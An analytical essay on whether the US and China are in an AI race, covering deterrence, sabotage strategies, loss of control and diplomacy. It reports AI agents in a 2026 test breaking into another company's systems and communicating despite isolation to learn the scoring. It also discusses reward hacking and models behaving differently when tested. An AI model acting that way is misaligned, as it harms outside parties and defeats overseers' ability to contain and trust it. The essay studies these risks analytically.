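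A country can lose its independence more easily than its territory, because it may have to do as it is told if it relies on a rival's AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that, if AI becomes as powerful as some people in the industry expect, countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose most of their bargaining power. Even a friendly leader might attach conditions to sharing AI. Mateusz quotes a proposal by Amodei to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". A democracy might gladly support that strategy, but the Chinese Communist Party would see it as a threat to its rule. A country therefore loses less if the winner shares its values. Japan lost its independence during seven years of American occupation after the Second World War, then became a rich American ally.

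The leader could take a nuclear power's independence by force only by defeating its deterrent or frightening its rulers into not using it. If Fearon is right, doing either will remain very difficult, and a nuclear power that falls behind is more likely to lose allies, disputed territory and influence.

Winning the race would not by itself kill the people of the losing country. They could die if the leader exterminated them, attacked their nuclear forces and started a nuclear war, or lost control of its AI. In a nuclear war, the losing country's surviving weapons would kill many of the leader's people too, and an AI out of control could kill everyone, including the leader's own people. Only extermination by a leader safe from retaliation would match the claim that the winner takes everything and the loser dies. It would require both a strategic monopoly and a government willing to commit genocide.

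Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. A leader could coerce or invade them without first solving any of the problems Fearon describes, unless a nuclear power was willing to defend them. Most of these countries aren't trying to build AGI, so the countries with the most to lose from the race may not be taking part in it.

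## Would the winner get what it raced for?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence were powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race would threaten the survival of any country that took part. Supporters of racing assume instead that winning would make a country safer.

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that the case for racing needs. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to leap ahead suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and its AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about surviving. They derive three dangers, which a country would face in turn. A rival might attack before the AI was finished, the AI might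 escape control, and whoever did control it might take over the country.

The argument applies only to those who accept its assumptions. A government that expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, can still want to lead in it. Katzke and Futerman agree that seeking a general technological advantage is different from racing to superintelligence.

### Would a rival attack first?

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, every nuclear power would have a reason to stop its rivals from building it. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. In one war game they cite, players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Tight security might make an attack more likely, since a rival that can steal the leader's AI can keep up without attacking.

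They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then, they say, there is no rival to race against.
- The leader keeps its project secret. They doubt that anyone could hide the buildings, electricity and researchers it would need.
- The rival thinks it may win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

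A government might still race against a rival that hasn't grasped the stakes, because it expects the rival to grasp them later. The list also leaves out a rival that understands everything but doesn't dare to attack, because the leader can still threaten retaliation with ordinary nuclear weapons until its superintelligence is finished.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and so are less likely to start a war over it. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

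How much risk a rational government would run depends on how sure it is that it will otherwise be at its rival's mercy. Suppose that it considers domination exactly as bad as nuclear war, and that an attack that doesn't start a nuclear war has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival's project:

| Chance of domination without an attack | Highest risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
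| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% |

A government with ordinary doubts about superintelligence would hardly ever attack, but one that had lost them might attack despite terrible odds. A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI similarly finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Aschenbrenner wants governments to hold these beliefs. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the supremacy they had at the end of the Cold War, gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

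The leader could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state might show that it would not use a decisive advantage to "trample" others. Even partial reassurance could help. In the table, a rival that lowered its estimate of the chance of domination from 50 to 25 per cent would accept less than half as much risk of nuclear war. But a leader that bound itself not to dominate anyone would give up much of what supporters of racing expect victory to bring.

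### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals disable the project, by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none will make the bid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows both sides down, whereas in a race each side tries to slow the other down while speeding itself up.

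Tan thinks deterrence can't work in an AGI race because the loser can't strike back. In his model of a nuclear standoff, the risk of retaliation makes attacking a very bad bet. If an attacker loses 1 by attacking, has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, and loses another 50 if it fails, attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 460. In his AGI race, the disaster doesn't affect the decision because waiting doesn't prevent it. Sabotage avoids the problem of a loser who can't strike back, because it happens before anyone has won.

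The threat of sabotage still has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, work out who launched it and expect retaliation to succeed. AI improves in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to respond. A system's owner might hide its data centres, or rebuild them after an attack. The saboteur would also risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

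A commenter who writes as a contributor to the MAIM paper replies that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help would be a recognisable line. The fleet would probably take months to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* also treats fully automated research as the most plausible path to dominance. But companies are handing research over to AI gradually, and a spy might struggle to tell whether the last human researchers still mattered.

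*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that a state could escape the threat of attack by finishing its superintelligence before anyone struck. Its rivals would therefore watch for the slightest sign of danger, and the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the balance to be temporary at best. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

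States that wanted to preserve the balance would have to keep their own projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating their chips in a few known places. No country that meant to win would agree to that. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would instead make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against hostile AI, but RAND does not present it as a way to win the race or slow it down.

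Not all these objections to MAIM favor the leader. If governments would be too cautious to attack, the threat of sabotage won't deter anyone, but racing is also less likely to start a war. If they would attack on suspicion, Katzke and Futerman's first danger is real. Nobody knows which is true, because no government has had to decide whether to attack.

### What is in the horse?

Even a country that nobody attacked would have to control the AI it had built. Grace imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each hurrying to finish before its enemies do. A horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn which from how fast its neighbours are pulling.

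Some readers of her essay object that soldiers from a neighbour's horse would attack your city too, so all the competitors are inside the same walls. The objection is good, because the models of the race also assume that loss of control ruins everyone. But it doesn't make your own horse any safer, and if each horse might contain soldiers, a second one adds to the danger. One of these readers concludes that a competitor should either play as hard as it can or find a way to stop the whole game, and adds that the game has no good outcome for the billions of people who aren't playing.

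Katzke and Futerman argue that the military advantage that makes superintelligence attractive also makes losing control of it worse. This seems right, because an AI able to defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat its owner's. They also argue that this advantage makes loss of control more likely, since only very rapid progress would put one country so far ahead, and that speed would leave little time to correct the AI.

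That inference is weaker, because a country might gain a decisive advantage slowly, just as the follower fell behind slowly in some of Sytsma's simulations. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would anticipate this and intervene, or would get the technology themselves. Even if they are right, they have shown only that loss of control is more likely than otherwise. They say they take no position on how likely it is, but conclude a few paragraphs later that the probability is high. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default outcome of fully automated AI research at full speed.

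Rendall and colleagues explain why a superintelligence might not do what its owners want. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that seems good, but the rewards are an imperfect substitute for what people want, and AI often finds unintended ways to earn them. An AI may also behave well in training for many reasons, some of which might lead it to behave badly elsewhere. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and isn't switched off, so it could be dangerous without being hostile.

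Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the experts in a 2023 survey gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, whether superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

A race makes the problem harder by taking time and money away from safety research and by discouraging rivals from working on it together. It also lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent.

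### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 developers temporarily lost control of some of their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had also exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

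METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It fits their point that AI can do harm without hostility, since an outside company suffered a serious attack just for the sake of a test score. It also shows that OpenAI's barriers failed and that OpenAI was slow to notice.

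The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. OpenAI had assigned them hacking work, and they took it too far rather than inventing a new task. The company moved to contain them once it knew. We also can't tell from these agents how a superintelligence would behave. It might understand better what people wanted, or it might be better at hiding what it was doing.

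The incident is better evidence about developers than about superintelligence. A company that couldn't contain these agents in a test has given governments little reason to trust it with far more capable ones in the last months of a race. Passing more tests would not settle whether governments should trust it, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

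### Who would hold the power at home?

Katzke and Futerman suggest that if the AI stays under control, one company, the head of a project or part of the national security establishment might control it. If those in control could defeat any foreign army, they might also be able to defeat everyone else in their own country. A coup would then be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "*internal* dictators".

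A decisive weapon doesn't always give a leader more power at home. American presidents have been able to destroy whole countries since the 1950s, but nuclear weapons don't help them arrest political opponents. Superintelligence would be different if it could do the work of soldiers, police and spies, as Aschenbrenner expects. The danger at home comes from AI that can be used selectively against people, so a country that won the race with only a perfect missile shield would have much less to fear.

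The people who order a race might not control the AI it produces. In the United States, a company's chief executive might control it at first, and then the president or the security agencies if the government stepped in. The Chinese Communist Party's leaders also have reason to worry about whoever runs their project, since a security chief with a superintelligence could overthrow them. Ordinary citizens of either country might have less power than before even if their side won.

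Katzke and Futerman think the AI would need to refuse illegal orders, as we hope soldiers would. An AI that obeys every order is ideal for a coup, but one that sometimes refuses has to judge when to, and may judge badly. Countries that raced in secret would have little time for public debate about which orders the AI should refuse. Katzke and Futerman also raise the possibility that superintelligence can't be made compatible with democracy, but they don't show that dividing control among several institutions would fail.

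### How the dangers add up

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, but one of their own examples shows how much this depends on the probabilities assumed. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

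Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would take such gambles. They compare the gambles to the view behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that losing to an enemy was worse than risking nuclear war.

The other two dangers can reverse the decision. If there is also a 15 per cent chance that going ahead provokes a war as bad as defeat, the total risk of going ahead is 23.5 per cent, and holding back is safer. Adding a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad coup raises the risk to 31 per cent. The United States would then need to be only 69 per cent sure that China would also hold back. No single danger has to be large, but together they have to outweigh the risk of holding back.

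Katzke and Futerman's payoff table suggests that governments need much less assurance. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, assuming the table lists the column player's payoff first. (If it lists the row player's first, as is usual, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma.) On the first reading, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. A threshold of either 11 or 90 per cent is consistent with a stag hunt, but governments could reach the lower one far more easily.

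Inspections could provide some of this assurance. According to a study by Coe and Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman cite, arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheats often reveal military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, since satellites can already see the enormous data centres needed to build it. But they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites might make projects harder to spot. In that case, a country might race in secret without provoking a war, but a treaty would be harder to verify.

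They also think a treaty would need little enforcement, because the prospect of war would be frightening enough. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly permits "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, including airstrikes as a last resort, because some states may wrongly expect to benefit from building it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, notes that such enforcement assumes others can monitor dangerous progress and stop it in time.

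### Can a lead buy safety?

Supporters of racing answer the danger of losing control with Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lot would have to go right for the plan to work. The United States would have to get far ahead without provoking an attack, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

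Safety can also conflict with peace. A rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, but a lead long enough to allow time for safety work may take away that hope. A leader that paused for six months just before reaching superintelligence would also give its rival six more months to attack. The pause might instead reassure the rival, but only if the rival could verify the pause and didn't expect the leader to dominate it afterwards.

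The record of leaders' behaviour is short and mixed. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. During the year that GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index, the company promised research on controlling superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Within a year, both heads of the research team had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

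The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that leaders will give up some time for safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused for weeks, after something had gone wrong, and neither made the long, planned stop Aschenbrenner has in mind. Governments have no better record, since the United States kept building missiles after it learned it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. None of these leaders thought they were about to build a superintelligence. Believing that might have made them more careful or more hurried.

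Another argument for racing is that safety researchers need the most capable models. But they can learn a great deal from a model a few months behind the best, so this is a reason to let AI improve but not to be first. They can also use AI to help with the research, though they would have to check its work carefully if it might behave differently when it detected a test.

The last argument is that a careful winner is better than a careless one. Suppose that a careful developer's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin and a careless developer's has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it joins and has even odds of winning, the risk falls to 20 per cent. But if the competition adds 15 percentage points to the risk from each developer, the overall risk is 35 per cent, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. Joining helps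 only if it adds less than 10 points to the risk from each and the developer is right that it is the more careful one.

A country can also make its rivals safer without beating them. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a government that discovered how to control AI would have good reason to share the method, even if it was behind in the race.

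## Are the United States and China in such a race?

A country can want to be very good at AI without racing to AGI, but Americans who want their country to race usually assume that China is racing to AGI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. In 2025, they thought no such race had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. A government that expected AGI to determine who ruled the world would have been unlikely to allow the last two.

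### What the Chinese government is aiming for

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's more recent plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

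China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country won any of those technologies the way one might win a race to superintelligence. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests something useful in many industries rather than a machine that rivals the human mind.

A government with a secret AGI project would not put it in a published plan, so its actions are better evidence. Such a project would need an enormous number of chips under central control, and Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to gather them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke also found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, they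 wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not reach it.

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu AI, whose leaders say they want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But China's largest companies are much richer than Zhipu. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is still far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres.

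This evidence doesn't show what China would do if it had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it doesn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale because they have too few advanced chips and too little capital. China may therefore be concentrating on adoption partly because American export controls have left it little choice. If so, the evidence that China isn't racing is also some evidence that the controls work.

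A shortage of chips doesn't explain everything. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, argues that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. So does Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. People who believe this have less reason to race for the biggest language model, even if they have plenty of chips. They may still want to reach AGI first by another route, and Zhu's institute exists to look for one.

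### Chinese talk of superintelligence

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem to be racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". China's five-year plan mentioned AGI in March 2026. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who dislikes the race but keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him, also talks as if he is in a race.

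Company heads don't set government policy, and they have reason to impress investors. But their ambitions would matter if the government changed its mind, because it could then take over existing projects. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Plans written in 2025 can't refute a prediction about what Beijing will do when AI is more powerful. They also predate the summer of 2026, when, if Amodei is right, AI began to advance drastically faster.

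The evidence is therefore fairly good that the Chinese government wasn't running a crash programme to build AGI by the spring of 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what the government would do if it came to believe that AGI was close, or that the United States was about to build it.

### Who promoted the story of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book, Ó hÉigeartaigh checks the story of a US-China race against public statements and the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. He finds no support for the idea that China is racing to build AGI. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

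He and three co-authors then examined how technology companies had used the story to get what they wanted from Washington, in a study called *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). One of the co-authors set out much of the material in the Transformer article, which includes these examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
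- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

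Defence contractors also used the idea of a race. Palantir and Scale AI called for a bigger military AI budget to counter China, and both won large contracts. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them their government's support.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that the United States can stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. They disagree about what winning means, so the claim that America is in a race doesn't by itself favour either policy.

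These examples show who repeated the story and what they wanted, but not how many of the lobbyists believed what they said or how much the lobbying changed policy, since many officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Transformer allows that some of the lobbyists were sincere. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against an all-out bid for superintelligence. He would have had little reason to do so if he were interested only in selling AI to the Pentagon.

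A claim isn't false just because someone has a motive for making it. Chinese officials have an interest in playing down their ambitions, just as American companies have an interest in exaggerating them. The critics have connections too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for some of the research behind the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. The best response is to rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as where the chips are.

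A government can also reasonably fear a race that isn't happening. The United States began the original Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued.

### Selling chips to the other side

The United States doesn't seem to be making policy as if the loser would lose everything. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, an AI chip, to China, which annoyed Washington's national security experts. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States hasn't been racing consistently either. They also note that in early 2025 the government's cost-cutting drive targeted most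 federal employees working on AI for dismissal.

Suppose the United States would give up a year of its output, about $30 trillion, to avoid losing the race. If selling chips to China raised China's chance of winning by just one percentage point, the sales would have to be worth $300 billion to the United States to make up for it, which is far more than they could bring in.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. A government that feared defeat might accept some risk now to keep its rival dependent. But the United States could exploit that dependence only by cutting off the supply, and China would keep the chips it had already bought. Sacks also defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. A country could lose that contest and still keep its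 independence, its army and most of its wealth.

On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened export controls again, because Chinese companies had been getting around them by using American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The same week, however, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports both, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's frustration at the Commerce Department for delaying other limits.

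Trump's offer makes sense if he sees the contest as commercial, with the United States selling last year's model and keeping the best for itself. It would also make sense if he thought the race would end within two years, after which China's purchases wouldn't matter, but he has given no sign of thinking so. The disagreements among his officials suggest a simpler explanation, which is that some of them may believe defeat would be total, but the government as a whole doesn't act on that belief.

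American AI companies behave much more like racers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that these companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify the race.

### How the belief can make itself true

Even if the race began as a fiction, it could become real. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. If the United States speeds up because it thinks China is racing, the Chinese government may see a threat and speed up too. Americans can then point to China's investment as proof that they were right. This is the security dilemma again, but started by a mistaken belief. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from the contributors to a collection of Cambridge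 essays, who think the idea of an arms race is powerful because it can fulfil itself, whether or not it is accurate.

Talk of a race can also weaken people in the rival country who argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

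The leader's progress can speed up its rival even if nobody in the rival's government is afraid. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach was worth trying, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government should take its influence on the rival into account. Doing so can change the best choice even in the prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, where racing is better for the government whatever the rival does. Suppose the rival watches the government first and is certain to race if the government does. If the government races, it gets the 2 points for a mutual race. If it holds back, it gets 3 if the rival does too and 0 if the rival races anyway. Holding back is therefore better if the chance that the rival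 races anyway is below one in three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in stages. They lower the value of racing to allow for its dangers and for doubts about a decisive advantage, then raise the value of mutual restraint to allow for the benefits of cooperation. The table shows how small the chance that the rival races despite our restraint must be for holding back to pay:

| Payoffs used | If the rival's choice doesn't depend on ours | If the rival is certain to race when we do |
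|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | Never pays | Below 33% |
| Racing worth less | Never pays | Below 67% |
| Racing worth less and cooperation worth more | Below 67% | Below 80% |

The exact percentages mean little, but the middle row reveals a weakness in the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at that stage, because racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint. But a government that couldn't influence its rival would still do better to race if it had any doubt that the rival would hold back. Racing would leave it no worse off if the rival held back and better off if the rival raced. Their case against racing therefore holds only if the rival responds to restraint or cooperation brings real gains.

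### Would China take advantage of restraint?

The table is based on the assumption that our restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Restraint might make the rival more likely to race if it saw a chance to get ahead. Chinese companies have already taken advantage of American openness. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models for use in distillation. An American official might reasonably doubt that a country whose companies do this would keep a promise to slow down.

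What the Chinese government would do depends on whether it sees a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. We can infer little about its view from distillation, because copying a chatbot doesn't risk ruin. Distillation does give racing ahead a drawback, since each better model that an American company sells gives its rivals something better to copy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want each side to be able to verify what the other is doing, rather than trust it, and to face penalties for cheating, such as severe economic sanctions. They admit that the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to even small violations, and that few people have proposed concrete ways to do this. This is a serious gap, because a country that expected to gain a decisive advantage wouldn't be deterred by sanctions that it could soon force others to lift.

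However, some kinds of restraint are hard for a rival to exploit. A country that requires its companies to test their models for dangerous abilities loses some time, but may avoid an accident that would harm it more than the delay. If it shares a method for keeping AI under control, its rival becomes safer without necessarily becoming stronger. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

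China currently has little cooperation to exploit. The international network of government AI safety institutes doesn't include Chinese institutions, and the United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers and policy experts, with government support, launched their own counterpart to the institutes and proposed international cooperation against serious AI risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation in China. The offer is encouraging, but it would be a better test of Chinese intentions if accepting it required China to give something up.

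### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence" throughout. Trump prefers that name because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the term doesn't show that either government expects AI far beyond human ability.

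The announced terms didn't require either country to slow down. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, which is longer than test scores suggest. He also said that he didn't want to open American AI up to China because the country in the lead has no reason to share.

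Still, two players in a zero-sum game would have no use for such a channel, so each government must think there is some AI incident that both would rather avoid or contain. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese government computers, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could then help both countries, if China believed it.

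That shared interest is real but narrow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after learning from the Cuban missile crisis how easily they might blunder into war, but they kept building missiles for decades. A channel for handling incidents can make a race less dangerous without making either side want to stop. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials, and not just between the American and Chinese leaders, suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable.

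In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He and Trump also agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The new American chip rule took effect the same day, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thought the two governments might prefer to start with farm trade, because AI and chips were much harder to agree on.

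Xi's remark is weak evidence that he is worried about AI, because a country that is behind would welcome a joint slowdown even if it were not worried. Suppose, as in one of the earlier examples, that victory is worth 1, defeat −1, ruin −9 and a permanent pause 0, and that the leader has a four-in-five chance of winning a race. The follower then prefers a joint pause to a race, however small the risk of ruin. The leader prefers to race unless it estimates that risk at more than about 6 per cent.

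Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and he says that the United States is far ahead. If he means both, he would rather race than pause, even if he could trust China to pause too. That means he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections wouldn't change his mind, since they could only assure him that China was keeping an agreement he didn't want.
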